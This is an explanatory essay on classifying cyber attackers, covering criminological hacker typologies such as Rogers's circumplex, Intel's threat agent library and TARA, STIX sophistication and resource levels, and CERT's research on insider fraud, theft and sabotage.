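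Motive also affects what a government can do after an attack. Police could arrest the Dutch teenager, but they cannot usually arrest a foreign intelligence officer, and NCTV observed in 2018 that attacks by states often had no consequences even when investigators identified the culprit. Governments had begun to accuse other states publicly instead. The Dutch government also phased out Kaspersky's antivirus software as a precaution, because a foreign state could compel a company on its territory to cooperate, though this would do nothing to stop an ordinary thief.

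Sorting attackers by type helps a company most in deciding which attackers to expect. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that in 2024 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled almost four times as many intrusions by financially motivated attackers as by state-backed ones. The figure covers only victims who called Mandiant, but a regional hospital with no secrets of interest to a foreign government can reasonably start by planning for extortion.

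The types are less useful during an attack, because defenders often learn which type they face too late. Attackers stole the contact details of Dutch police officers in September 2024, and the intelligence services did not attribute the theft to a Russian state-supported group until May 2025, long after the police had to fix the security gap. NCTV (2025) therefore advises the average organisation not to "fixate on the complex threat landscape" and to get the basic protections right first.

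## Typologies of hackers from criminology and psychology

Criminologists and psychologists have been sorting hackers into types since the 1980s. They mostly study individuals, to learn why people start breaking into computers and whether they are likely to go on to worse offences. Most of their typologies rest on very little data, and several are based mainly on earlier typologies.

### Landreth's five types and Hollinger's three

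One of the first typologies came from a hacker. Bill Landreth belonged to a group called the Inner Circle and was caught tapping into the systems of GTE Telenet, a data network company. Landreth (1985), in *Out of the Inner Circle*, sorted hackers by what they want from a computer:

- Novices, aged about 12 to 14, want to make mischief and soon get bored.
- Students want to learn everything they can about the system and its data.
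- Tourists want the challenge of getting in, and often leave after a few minutes.
- Crashers want attention, and destroy data to get it.
- Thieves want to profit, and usually work for the company they are robbing.

Landreth also described five levels of effort. A hacker at the first level spends a few minutes trying obvious account names such as DEMO. At the third he makes 40 to 70 educated guesses at a password, and at the fifth he may bribe employees or plant bugs. Most hackers work their way up, so an intruder who starts at the fifth level is very likely a Thief. *Out of the Inner Circle* gives success rates, such as about 90 percent at the fourth level, but these are Landreth's estimates from his own experience.

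*Computer Hackers Follow A Guttman-Like Progression* (Hollinger, 1988) is based on interviews with 11 students at the University of Florida. Three belonged to a group of five who had taken over a university computer's account system in 1985, and they gave their interviews as community service. Hollinger picked the other eight at random from a programming class. He divided those who admitted violations into pirates, who copied software; browsers, who also looked through other people's files; and crackers, who also altered or sabotaged files and crashed or tried to crash computers.

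On a Guttman scale, anyone who has done a more serious act has also done the less serious ones. Hollinger's five crackers fitted this pattern, but four of the 11 students reported nothing significant, so the other two categories had only two people between them. He also interviewed the students only once, so the pattern cannot show that anyone began with piracy and moved on to sabotage. Hollinger called the study a pretest. More interestingly, half of the eight students in his random sample admitted to about as much as the three known offenders did.

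### Rogers's types and the circumplex

In *A New Hacker Taxonomy*, the psychologist Marcus Rogers combined these schemes with several later ones into seven types, arranged roughly by skill: beginners with ready-made "tool kits", cyber-punks, internals (malicious employees and former employees), coders, old guard hackers, professional criminals and cyber-terrorists. He collected no new data and conceded that a person might fit more than one type.

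Rogers (2005), in *The Development of a Meaningful Hacker Taxonomy*, revised the list to eight:

| Type | Skill | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Little; relies on other people's tools | Thrills, acceptance by other hackers |
| Cyber-punk | Can write simple programs | Media attention, sometimes money |
| Internal | Fairly high; often works in IT | Revenge |
| Petty thief | Learns what the crime requires | Money, sometimes revenge |
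| Virus writer | Varies | Varies; Rogers included the type only as a placeholder |
| Old guard | Deep | Curiosity, intellectual challenge |
| Professional criminal | High | Money |
| Information warrior | Highest | Patriotism |

Ranking hackers by skill alone would put the old guard hacker, who wants a puzzle, close to the professional criminal, who wants money. Rogers therefore used a circumplex, a circular diagram that psychologists use for things such as personality traits. Related traits lie close together, unrelated traits are at right angles, and opposed traits face each other. The cosine of the angle between two traits works as an idealised correlation, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposites.

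Rogers modified the diagram so that direction represents motive and distance from the centre represents skill. An analyst can place an offender in three steps:

1. Identify the main motive, which gives the direction from the centre.
2. Estimate the offender's skill, which gives the distance in that direction.
3. Compare the resulting point with its neighbours. Two offenders in the same direction want similar things, even if one is far more skilled.

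Rogers classes Mafiaboy, a Canadian teenager who flooded large websites with traffic in 2000, as a novice, so Mafiaboy belongs near the centre, in the direction of thrill-seeking. Rogers's example of a cyber-punk is Kevin Mitnick, an American hacker who became a consultant after his conviction. Mitnick belongs somewhat further out, in the direction of media attention, which is close to thrill-seeking because both involve a wish to impress people. An analyst who thought Mitnick had acted mainly out of curiosity would move him round towards the old guard. Rogers has no rule for settling such a disagreement or for converting a motive into an angle.

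Mafiaboy's place near the centre also does not measure how much damage he did. Rogers cites his attacks to show what unskilled people can do.

The positions of the types are also hypotheses. Rogers based them on the literature and asked later researchers to measure the correlations. In a 2007 Information Security News article, he expected the field to develop "like an ornithology", with other people adding subgroups to his basic structure. He was less hopeful in a later piece for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, where he wrote that after almost 20 years of studying hackers, "we really know very little".

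Seebruck revised the circumplex in 2015 because existing typologies neglected people who hack for political or social reasons. His types include hacktivists and "crowdsourcers", large groups who work together to obtain information that is often confidential. He also replaced the single position for each type with a weighted arc that can cover several motives, such as those of a hacktivist who believes in a cause but also enjoys the publicity. Seebruck based the revision on published case studies and earlier typologies, without a new sample of offenders, so it did not improve the evidence for those motives.

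### The Hackers Profiling Project

Raoul Chiesa, a former hacker, tried to collect the missing data by asking hackers about themselves. He and his colleagues began the Hackers Profiling Project in 2004 at the Institute for Security and Open Methodologies, a non-profit organisation. Their questionnaire covered respondents' family and work, their relations with the authorities and other hackers, and their targets, methods and motives.

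*Profiling Hackers* (UNICRI, 2008), the UN crime research institute's announcement of the project's book, mentions 205 online questionnaires. Chiesa's 2009 conference presentation, also titled *Profiling Hackers*, reports 1,200 received by August 2009, including 500 full and 573 compact versions. He does not explain the other 127.

The presentation has nine profiles. The last two columns below give the effect that Chiesa thought a hacker's own conviction and technical obstacles would have in deterring him:

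| Profile | Age | Motive | Own conviction | Technical obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wannabe lamer" | 9–16 | Fashion, boasting | Almost none | High |
| Script kiddie | 10–18 | Anger, media attention | High | High |
| Cracker | 17–30 | Power, media attention | None | Medium |
| Ethical hacker | 15–50 | Curiosity, altruism | High | None |
| Quiet, paranoid, skilled hacker | 16–40 | Curiosity, for selfish ends | None | None |
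| Cyber-warrior | 18–50 | Money | None | None |
| Industrial spy | 22–45 | Money | None | None |
| Government agent | 25–45 | Espionage, counter-espionage | Not given | Not given |
| Military hacker | 25–45 | Monitoring, controlling or crashing systems | Not given | Not given |

If the last column is right, ordinary security measures will deter most beginners, which agrees with the Defense Science Board's advice on its lowest tiers. Chiesa also rated the deterrent effect of laws as nil for all seven profiles he scored. One would partly expect this from his method, because people whom the law had already deterred from hacking would have no reason to fill in a questionnaire for hackers.

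The amount of evidence behind any one row is hard to determine. Chiesa and his colleagues based some profiles on personal meetings, and they considered the replies that came through magazines low quality. In 2009 they had not yet begun collecting the attacks on decoy computers that they planned to compare with the profiles. The age ranges also overlap so much that a 17-year-old could fit four of the nine profiles.

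### Tests against data on offenders

Typologists have mostly added new types without adding data. Chng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Hacker types, motivations and strategies*, combined earlier work into 13 types with seven main motives. Their list keeps Landreth's students, Rogers's petty thieves and Seebruck's crowdsourcers. *Characterising Cybercriminals*, a review from the same year, examined sample sizes and whether other researchers could repeat the studies. The review warns that gaps in the research may limit how far anyone can draw robust conclusions.

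Moeckel (2019), in *Examining and Constructing Attacker Categorisations*, criticised this habit of building typologies on one another and started from cases instead. She coded more than 200 public documents about digital banking crime, including news reports and profiles of criminals, and regrouped the attackers until she found no reason in the documents to make further changes. Most of her eight types, such as insiders, ideologists and criminal gangs, are familiar. But she also found "supporters", who include money mules and the people who handle a gang's recruitment or customer service. They may have no technical skill, so a typology of hackers would miss them even though the crime depends on them. Her method covers state attackers poorly because they rarely appeared in the documents.

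Researchers can also classify acts instead of people. In *Development and testing of a dimensional typology of cyberdeviance*, Machande used a study of 20 people to identify five dimensions on which online misconduct varies. In a second study, 268 participants rated 16 kinds of behaviour on those dimensions. The behaviours fell into three groups: data-oriented, interpersonal and "non-prototypical". Classifying acts avoids forcing a person who does several things into one type. But the ratings show which acts people consider similar, not whether the same offenders commit them.

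According to Dark Reading's *How Noob Website Hackers Can Become Persistent Threats*, the criminologists Christian Howell and David Maimon tracked 241 new hackers for a year as they defaced websites, and found four distinct trajectories. These results suggest that beginners don't all follow the single upward route suggested by Hollinger's ladder, and that their early activity gives some warning of who will become a persistent threat.

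According to SoS-VO's summary of the study, Howell and Maimon found their subjects through Zone-H, a site to which people submit defacements. The sample therefore favours hackers who want recognition. A defacer who stops submitting to the site may have given up, or he may have moved on to a more profitable crime that he does not publicise.

It is also hard to tell from a record of attacks whether someone is becoming more skilled. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) describes a collection of 16 underground forums with more than 54 million posts. The largest, Hackforums, has separate boards for beginners, tutorials and hacking tools. A novice who downloads a better tool may do as much damage as one who has studied the tutorials for a year, but learn almost nothing.

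In *Criminal Expertise and Hacking Efficiency*, Moneva, Ruiter and Meinsma propose judging expertise by how an offender moves through the "kill chain", the sequence of phases in an attack. They assume that the most efficient offenders follow the phases in order. The method uses what hackers do rather than what they say about themselves, but it might underrate an expert who skips a phase because they already have a stolen password.

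### Objections, and why police still use types

Rogers thought that much of the research had studied the wrong people. Many researchers accepted a person's own word that he was a hacker, and online surveys could not prevent someone from answering several times. Students who copied software were easy to find but unlike most other offenders. Studying only convicted hackers would avoid relying on people's own claims, but it would miss many professional criminals, who in Rogers's view tend never to be caught. Chiesa told Dark Reading, in *'Profiler' Hacks Global Hacker Culture* (2008), that his team had feared "only the fake ones" would reply to his questionnaires. They travelled to meet hackers in person, but this helped only with those willing to meet them.

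Rogers's types also overlap because, like the governments' lists, they mix criteria. A bank clerk who downloads his first hacking tool to steal money is a novice by skill, an internal by access and a petty thief by motive.

A person's type may also change with age. Rogers cites research by Sarah Gordon suggesting that virus writers quit by their mid to late twenties. Landreth estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the system operators he had spoken to claimed to have been hackers themselves. His figure is anecdotal, but it suggests that a beginner who gains skill may later become a system operator.

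Police and prevention workers can answer that they need categories anyway. Germany's federal police devoted part of a literature study, Bässmann's *Täter im Bereich Cybercrime* (2015), to types of offender. An officer with the names of 50 teenagers who bought an attack tool must decide whom to warn and whom to investigate, and would waste time treating them all as professional criminals. Rogers compares the single word "hacker" to a category that contains both shoplifters and murderers.

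This is a good argument for rough categories when a mistake does little harm, as when an officer warns a teenager who would have stopped anyway. It is a weaker argument for the Hackers Profiling Project's larger ambition of working out an attacker's type from the traces he leaves, because skilled attackers often use simple tools and their traces may look like a beginner's. Early intervention does not require a personality type, because an officer can count someone's attacks but has to guess at the motive.

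### "Script kiddie"

Everyday security language has adopted few of Rogers's labels. People say "insider" where he wrote "internal", and "script kiddie" where he wrote "Novice". "Script kiddie" is an insult for someone who runs programs that more skilled people wrote, and it would fit many attackers in the Defense Science Board's Tier I. The term now appears in official and academic writing, including the Dutch government's 2018 threat matrix and Madarie's *Hackers' Motivations* (2017), which uses it for novices.

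Writers still disagree about whom the term "script kiddie" covers. Chiesa's script kiddies are angry 10- to 18-year-olds looking for media attention, while *Cream Skimming the Underground* applies the term to home users with limited computing skills, regardless of age or temperament. Both describe people who depend on other people's tools. Rogers's old guard hackers write many of those tools and post them for anyone to use, so a script kiddie can launch an attack much more sophisticated than their own skills would allow.

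## Attacker archetypes for company risk assessment: Intel's threat agent library

The chipmaker Intel found that its risk assessors pictured different people when they heard a word such as "spy" or "hacker", so they could not easily share or compare results. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) also reports that teams kept renegotiating their definitions during a project, which it calls "threat creep", and spent too much of their budgets on whichever attackers were in the news.

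Intel began looking for standard definitions of threat agents in 2005 and found none detailed enough. Nearly two dozen specialists, some with backgrounds in law enforcement or physical security, then helped write a library of archetypes. Each archetype is a named, fixed profile of a typical attacker or careless insider. Intel uses the library for planning and did not intend it for identifying culprits after an attack.

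### Eight attributes

Eight attributes define each archetype. The last column gives the profile of one of them, the Mobster:

| Attribute | What it records | Possible values | Mobster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the person means harm | Hostile, non-hostile | Hostile |
| Access | Position relative to the company | Internal, external | External |
| Outcome | What the person hopes to gain | Theft, business advantage, technical advantage, damage, embarrassment | Theft |
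| Limits | How far the person will go | Professional code, the law, minor offences, major offences | Major offences |
| Resources | The organisation behind the person | Individual, club, contest, team, organisation, government | Organisation |
| Skill | Training and expertise | None, minimal, operational, adept | Adept |
| Objective | What the person does to the asset | Copy, destroy, injure, take, don't care | Take |
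| Visibility | How much the person hides | Overt, covert, clandestine, don't care | Covert |

These attributes allow 38,400 combinations if each takes one value. Intel kept the number of archetypes small because assessors had been spending extra days or weeks considering spies with every possible mixture of money and skill. Casey writes that there are 22 archetypes, but his tables list only 21, of which 18 are hostile.

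Several of the archetypes replace the word "hacker". A Cyber Vandal breaks in for thrills, and a Data Miner gathers information professionally from outside the company. An Internal Spy is a trusted insider who does the same work, usually for money. A Government Cyberwarrior causes disruption on a national scale.

The Mobster manages an organised crime group. "Covert" means the victim learns of the attack but not who was behind it. Casey expected such groups to want Intel's processors, which were easy to steal and resell, as well as its designs and its employees' personal data. Their methods range from manipulating insiders, such as by blackmailing an employee who gambles online, to armed robbery. An assessor who read only "external" in the access row could therefore miss the Mobster's use of insiders, which is one of its main methods.

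The Legal Adversary is the company's opponent in a lawsuit, whether or not the suit has merit. This archetype is hostile, external and adept, but stays within the law. It tries to disrupt the company or obtain its designs and business data. A firewall would not stop a lawyer from getting confidential documents through a court order, but most lists of hackers would leave such a lawyer out.

Casey strongly recommends choosing archetypes by their attributes, because people have preconceptions about the names. If someone has damaged a machine that only insiders can reach, the assessor should start with everyone with internal access. A high accident rate among new staff might then point to the Untrained Employee, whom a team looking for a "hacker" would have overlooked.

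### Adding motivation

Intel originally left motivation out of the library because it believed its defences would be the same whether an attacker wanted fame or money. It changed its mind after using the library in risk assessments. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) gives the example of a disgruntled employee, whom a company might be able to help with counselling before he does any harm.

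The 2015 version has ten motivations: accident, coercion, disgruntlement, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal financial gain, personal satisfaction and "unpredictable". Intel had started with four and hoped to give each archetype one, but this proved too simple. The team was surprised by how much an organisation's motives could differ from those of the people who work for it. A crime group wants profit and dominance over its rivals, but one of its members may want only a share of the money, or may be acting under threat. Casey suggests this difference may explain why earlier attempts to assign motives to organisations failed to predict their attacks.

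Motivation also affects how long an attack lasts. A spy who believes in a cause may work quietly for years, while a vandal looking for excitement soon loses interest.

### Threat Agent Risk Assessment in one case

Intel's companion method, Threat Agent Risk Assessment (TARA), narrows an immense number of possible attacks to the likeliest, according to Intel's *Prioritizing Information Security Risks with Threat Agent Risk Assessment* (2010). It uses the archetypes with two more libraries, which *TARA (the Threat Agent Risk Assessment)* (2011) describes. One lists known weaknesses, and the other lists attackers' objectives and the methods they are most likely to use. (MITRE has a different method with the same initials.)

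Suppose a company that makes aircraft engines has just laid off 40 people, and criminals have recently extorted money from two of its suppliers. Its assessors would work through six steps:

1. They rate the threat that each archetype currently poses. The Disgruntled Employee and the Mobster score high, and the Cyber Vandal scores low.
2. They keep the archetypes whose threat exceeds what managers will accept, in this case the first two.
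3. They write down what each of these wants.
4. They list the methods that each would probably use.
5. They compare those methods with the company's weaknesses. A method that matches an open weakness is a likely exposure, and they rank the exposures by how bad the consequences would be.
6. They direct money and staff to the exposures at the top of the list.

Steps 3 to 5 might produce this table:

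| Archetype | Objective | Likely method | Open weakness | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobster | Extort money | Trick an employee into revealing a password | Remote access needs only a password | The factory stops and designs leak |
| Disgruntled Employee | Stop production | Log in with an old account and delete files | Accounts stay open for a week after dismissal | The factory stops |
| Mobster | Sell stolen equipment | Walk out with engine parts | None, because guards check every vehicle | – |

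The first row ranks highest and the third drops out. CIO Wiki's *Threat Agent Risk Assessment (TARA)* notes that an assessment is useless unless it supports a decision. This one supports decisions to require a second proof of identity for remote access and to close accounts on the day someone leaves the company.

TARA also discards weaknesses that none of the chosen archetypes would use. If the company's public website runs on an outdated server, the assessors might ignore the server because only a Cyber Vandal would want to deface the site. But a Mobster might break into the same server to reach the internal network. If the library of methods omits that route, TARA will leave a serious exposure off the list.

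### How the attributes entered STIX

STIX, a format for sharing data about attacks, began as a specification that the US Department of Homeland Security contributed to the standards body OASIS (2021). Casey offered Intel's work for free to the group drafting version 2.0 (OASIS, *Threat actor classification info for today's meeting*, 2016).

The group accepted much of it. In OASIS's *STIX Version 2.0. Part 1*, which appeared in July 2017, OASIS credits Intel's 2007 paper for its scale of resources and the 2015 paper for its list of motivations. It changed a few names, such as "disgruntlement" to "revenge". The six resource levels are Intel's:

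- *Individual*: one person with ordinary means.
- *Club*: volunteers who keep in touch over a long period, such as activists who trade tips on a blog.
- *Contest*: people who come together briefly for a single goal.
- *Team*: a formal group with a leader, usually in one region.
- *Organization*: a larger body, such as a company or crime syndicate, usually working in several regions.
- *Government*: a body that controls public assets and is very well resourced.

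The middle of the order is doubtful, since a contest does not obviously have more resources than a club. Intel ranked contests higher because it assumed that people in them had more skill.

OASIS credits nobody for its scale of sophistication, but the drafters' emails show where much of it came from. In OASIS's *Threat Actor Sophistication Levels* (2016), one participant traces the existing levels to the security firm iSight and supports using the Defense Science Board's tiers instead. Another had pasted the definitions of Tiers I to V into the discussion. The published scale follows them closely:

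| STIX level | Ability | Matching Board tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs tools without understanding them | – |
| Minimal | Uses well-known tools and relies on others for the plan | I |
| Intermediate | Uses existing toolkits well and plans its own attacks | – |
| Advanced | Builds tools for publicly known flaws | II |
| Expert | Finds and uses unknown malicious code | III |
| Innovator | Works in well-funded teams that discover new flaws | IV |
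| Strategic | Plants flaws in products or supply chains, as a state | V |

The description of "strategic" repeats the Board's Tier V almost word for word. The description of "none" includes Intel's phrase "random acts of disruption or destruction", and the description of "innovator" reuses text from an earlier scale, STIX Project's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*. The participant who favoured the Board's tiers had warned against combining several taxonomies, because overlaps between them could cause confusion.

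OASIS fixed one fault in the Board's Tier III by dropping the criminal motive. But it kept the remark that these attackers target executives, so the tier still mixes whom attackers target with how skilled they are.

STIX also separated skill from resources. In Intel's library, anyone backed by an organisation has access to at least "adept" skill. While STIX was being drafted, Casey proposed new wording for the "contest" resource level on an OASIS mailing list, with three question marks in place of the minimum skill. The published standard has no minimums, so an analyst can record a rich gang that only runs purchased tools as "minimal" in sophistication and "organization" in resources, or a highly skilled person working alone as "innovator" and "individual".

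The current STIX standard (OASIS, 2025) keeps most of these definitions but no longer cites Intel, so readers cannot see where the resource levels and motivations came from. RAND is one of the later users of STIX and refers to it in a footnote to its framework for protecting AI models.

### A model for banks

Companies can also start with what attackers do. *Enhanced Cyber Threat Model for Financial Services Sector (FSS) Institutions* (Fox, Arnoth and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach. MITRE produced it for the Department of Homeland Security after surveying 21 threat models and frameworks, including Intel's, and interviewing executives at 11 large financial institutions.

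The 2018 model is detailed enough for designing tests and war games, but it leaves out specifics about individual attacker groups, which defenders of a live network need. It lists many things an attacker might do to a bank's computers, drawn mainly from ATT&CK and from CAPEC, another MITRE catalogue of attack methods. Users join these events into scenarios, as Fox and colleagues did for two real campaigns against banks, Carbanak and Buhtrap.

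A bank considering a new security product could mark which events on the list the product would help to stop, without first deciding whether the attacker was a Mobster or a Data Miner. But the model covers only cyber attacks on a single institution's information technology. It excludes other fraud that loses the bank money, such as when a criminal phones a clerk and obtains a payment by posing as a manager.

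### Do archetypes improve decisions?

The evidence is mostly about speed. In one project at Intel's factories, the library cut risk assessment time by an estimated 30 percent, because participants no longer had to agree on definitions and could read them before meetings. In a 2015 paper, Casey claims a 60 percent cut in "risk management time" but doesn't explain how Intel measured it. Intel also expected its assessments to become more accurate and consistent, but Casey reports no test of either. Intel could have had two teams assess the same factory, one with the library and one without, and compared their results with later incidents.

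In 2016 Casey named the Department of Homeland Security among the library's users, and *Understanding information security threats*, a blog post from the telecommunications company Global Crossing, called the library a useful tool. At Intel, *A Field Guide to Insider Threat* (Casey, 2015) used the library and other material to identify the 60 most likely ways for an insider to cause harm. These examples don't establish that users chose better defences.

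Archetypes can also preserve outdated ideas about attackers. In 2007, the Mobster's objective was to "take" an asset, which Intel defined as leaving the company without access to it. Many extortionists now copy a victim's files as well as locking them. A team that planned only for the 2007 profile might buy backups but have no plan for a gang that threatens to publish the copies.

Intel reviewed its threat ratings every six months, but raising the Mobster's rating would not correct the objective in his profile. The hostile archetypes in the 2015 paper are the same 18 as in 2007. OASIS has revised its own list of attacker types, and the 2025 text includes private companies that sell attack tools and services, which version 2.0 left out. Casey allowed for this kind of change by letting each project adapt or extend the archetypes. That keeps them current, but if every team edits its own copy,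 they will again assess different attackers under the same names.

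## How the CERT programme classifies insiders

The CERT programme, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, based its classes of insider on court cases. It began this work with the US Secret Service in 2001. Their joint Insider Threat Study examined about 150 incidents in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. The researchers read the case files and interviewed people involved.

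Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004) reported on the banking and finance cases first, in *Insider Threat Study*. The insiders needed little technical skill and fitted no common profile, according to Route Fifty's *Secret Service and CERT analyze insider threats* (2004), and the losses ranged from a few hundred dollars to hundreds of millions. CERT eventually sorted insiders by what they did, because it found that saboteurs, thieves and fraudsters behaved differently from one another in the months before they acted.

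### The case database

By 2021 the database held more than 3,000 cases, according to the seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). For its main studies, CERT used crimes that took place in the United States, had been dealt with by an American court, and had left enough information to show what happened.

Staff then "code" each case by using court records and news reports to answer a fixed list of questions. A codebook defines the terms. For a theft, staff record when the insider last took something, how many days later he left the company, and how far off those dates might be. CERT gives several coders the same case and compares their answers with a master version. The Defense Science Board's tiers and Sandia's matrix had no such check. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing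 Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure but does not report how often the coders agreed.

### The classes

The table below describes the three largest classes. Its case counts come from the 2021 guide and exclude insiders who committed more than one of these crimes. The other columns are based on smaller, earlier studies.

| Class | Typical insider | Usual motive | Usual timing | Typical method | Cases |
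|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | An employee with an active account and no special skill | Money | While still employed | Misusing their own login or a colleague's | 659 |
| Theft of intellectual property | A scientist, engineer, programmer or salesperson | A new job or a rival business | Within a month of resigning | Copying files from their own area of work | 189 |
| IT sabotage | A technical employee with an administrator's access | Revenge | After dismissal or suspension | Using a secret account to alter or delete data | 146 |

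Another 85 insiders committed at least two of these three crimes. The remaining 235 of the chart's 1,314 incidents presumably belong to other classes.

CERT defines espionage as the theft of information that the US government has classified or controls. An engineer who copies turbine designs for a foreign company therefore commits theft of intellectual property, and would commit espionage only if the government had classified or controlled the designs. In *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*, Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) modelled spies alongside saboteurs to see what they had in common. CERT's public statistics mostly leave out espionage, so they contain no comparable data on the number of cases, motives or timing.

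Unintentional harm has no motive, and anyone might cause it, for example by emailing a customer list to the wrong address. CERT excluded such accidents from its 2011 and 2013 studies of theft, but the 2021 guide includes them in its definition of insider threat. The guide also lists misuse of authorised access and workplace violence as classes of insider threat.

### Two kinds of thief

Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, divided 48 thefts into two patterns.

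The Entitled Independent (27 cases) acts mostly alone. He has worked on a product for so long that he thinks of it as his. His employer refuses him a raise, a competitor offers him a job, and he copies the files before he leaves. More than a third of these insiders had no particular plan for what they took. One was fired and later broke into the company's office to see whether it had made progress on the product he had helped develop.

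The Ambitious Leader (21 cases) recruits insiders to steal for a larger purpose, such as starting a competing business. A department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents, sent in resignations for all of them over a weekend, and started work with them at a competitor the following week. This pattern includes all 12 thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company.

| | Entitled Independent | Ambitious Leader |
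|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Helped to develop what they stole | 37% | 62% |
| Explicitly deceived the employer | 22% | 43% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |

An employer has more chances to notice an Ambitious Leader. About half of the leaders had access to only part of what they wanted, so they had to recruit colleagues or ask for more access. One asked her supervisor for a place on a sensitive project a few weeks before she left the country with a company laptop.

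The evidence for "entitlement" is weak. Moore and colleagues inferred it partly from the fact that 60 percent of the Entitled Independents had either helped to develop the material or signed an agreement about who owned it. But signing an agreement that the employer owns the work is little evidence that an employee feels entitled to it. They also concluded that Entitled Independents were more likely than Ambitious Leaders to have helped develop what they stole, although the figures in the third row of the table show the opposite.

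Across both patterns, 56 percent stole something within a month of resigning. An employer could therefore check departing employees' computer logs, if it knew how far back to look. The 2013 paper estimates this from the 26 thefts, out of 93 in the database, that had usable dates. The researchers fitted a curve to the time between each insider's last theft and his departure. According to the curve, reviewing the last *n* days catches a share of 1 − (1 − 0.0205)ⁿ of the last thefts. For 60 days that is about 71 percent, close to the 70 percent from their simulation. Three weeks would catch slightly more than 30 percent.

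The curve was the best of those they tried, but the data still differed from it significantly. The sample also contained only people who stole before leaving and whose employers later found out, so it can't show how many thieves stay in their jobs. The calculation assumes that whoever reads the logs will recognise a theft. Moore and colleagues left telling theft from ordinary work to later research, so their statement that about 70 percent of thieves "can be caught" this way is too strong. The finding is still a sensible reason to keep at least two months of logs.

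### From unmet expectation to sabotage

CERT's best-known model describes how an employee becomes a saboteur. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, had examined 49 cases of sabotage. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, took the 30 with enough detail and mapped how the causes acted on one another over time. The dismissed administrator at the aircraft engine company could have followed this path:

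1. *Expectation.* For years his manager lets him run the network as he likes. The more freedom he gets, the more he expects.
2. *Precipitating event.* A new supervisor enforces the rules and takes away some of his privileges. He becomes disgruntled.
3. *Behavioural precursors.* He argues with colleagues and starts arriving late. In 97 percent of the 30 cases, supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour.
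4. *Sanctions.* The company reprimands him. This may stop the behaviour, or it may make him angrier and the behaviour worse.
5. *Technical precursors.* He creates a secret account and stops making backups. In 87 percent of the cases, the employer missed preparations of this kind.
6. *Unknown access paths.* The account gives him a way in that management doesn't know about, which makes his next preparations easier to hide. Three-quarters of the saboteurs created such a path.
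7. *Attack.* The company dismisses him and cancels his password. He logs in from home with the secret account and wipes the production system.

Cancelling the insider's password would not lock him out, because the company knows about only one of his accounts. Of the 49 saboteurs in the original study, 59 percent were former employees and 64 percent used remote access.

Managers who trust their staff may monitor them less and so notice fewer warning signs. They then trust the staff more and monitor them even less. Moore and colleagues call this the "trust trap".

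The model's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. All 30 saboteurs had "personal predispositions", but the term covers everything from drug addiction and bullying to poor hygiene and misused expenses. Many people with these problems never sabotage anything. The model can help a manager understand how a conflict might escalate, but not estimate how likely a resentful administrator is to attack. Moore and colleagues say that their findings cannot be generalised with confidence, and that their proposed countermeasures, such as offering counselling before punishment, rest on expert opinion.

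The model also applies to only one class of insider. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) found signs of disgruntlement in only 51 insiders, or 4.6 percent, and 34 of them were saboteurs. The true figure may be higher, because an employee's mood is often irrelevant to court records and news reports and so may be left out. In the original study, which used interviews, 57 percent of the saboteurs had seemed disgruntled to others.

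### Why insiders do not fit on a ladder

The Defense Science Board ranked attackers by the skill and resources they could bring to a target. Outsiders use much of both to get in, while insiders already have access. *One quarter of financial fraud incidents*, a summary of the 2004 banking study, reports that insiders used their own username and password in 43 percent of cases. In another 26 percent, they used someone else's account or an unattended terminal, or tricked someone into giving them access.

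Insiders often take the data out in equally simple ways. The 2021 guide reports that they used email in 141 incidents, removable media such as memory sticks in 90, paper in 80, the web in 61 and word of mouth in 42.

Giving insiders extra points for access would not let a ranking place them accurately, because a tier is supposed to describe an attacker whatever the target, and an insider's access applies to one organisation. A payroll clerk may be able to steal more from her employer than a skilled gang could, yet pose no threat to other companies. She can also lose that ability as soon as someone closes her account. Any single rank for all insiders, such as the third of RAND's five levels, is therefore only a rough average.

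Skill still matters in some cases. Of the 49 saboteurs, 86 percent held technical jobs. An engineer who can open only his own files must break into the rest or find an accomplice. Access saves an insider the work of getting in, but the work that remains depends on how well the employer has separated its systems. A company would learn more from asking what each employee could copy or destroy today than from giving "insiders" a rank. Gardner and colleagues similarly recommend listing the most important assets, finding out who can reach each one, and working out what damage each person could do.

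### Recruited and planted employees

Outsiders who lack access can get it through an insider. In the 2019 figures, outsiders had recruited or induced 157 insiders, or 14 percent, and 238 insiders had worked with at least one outsider. ZeroFox's *The Malicious Insider Threat* (2026) describes criminals offering an employee 40 percent of an expected $2.5 million ransom. SIFMA's *Navigating Insider Threats* cites a breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in which attackers bribed overseas staff, and which cost $400 million.

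Recruitment can also be gradual. In one of the 48 thefts, a woman looking for a new job met a man online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. She was reluctant at first, but as the friendship grew she sent him more and more of her employer's confidential information. The 2011 paper suggests that people in her position find it hard to stop because they have already invested so much and an accomplice can blackmail them.

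Other outsiders get themselves hired. Forrester's *Insider Incidents Can Happen To Anyone* recounts how KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a supposed IT worker who turned out to be a North Korean using a false identity. The company noticed him trying to install malware on his work laptop and stopped him. CERT's model of sabotage would have been little help, because he had no history of disappointed expectations and the warning signs were in his application.

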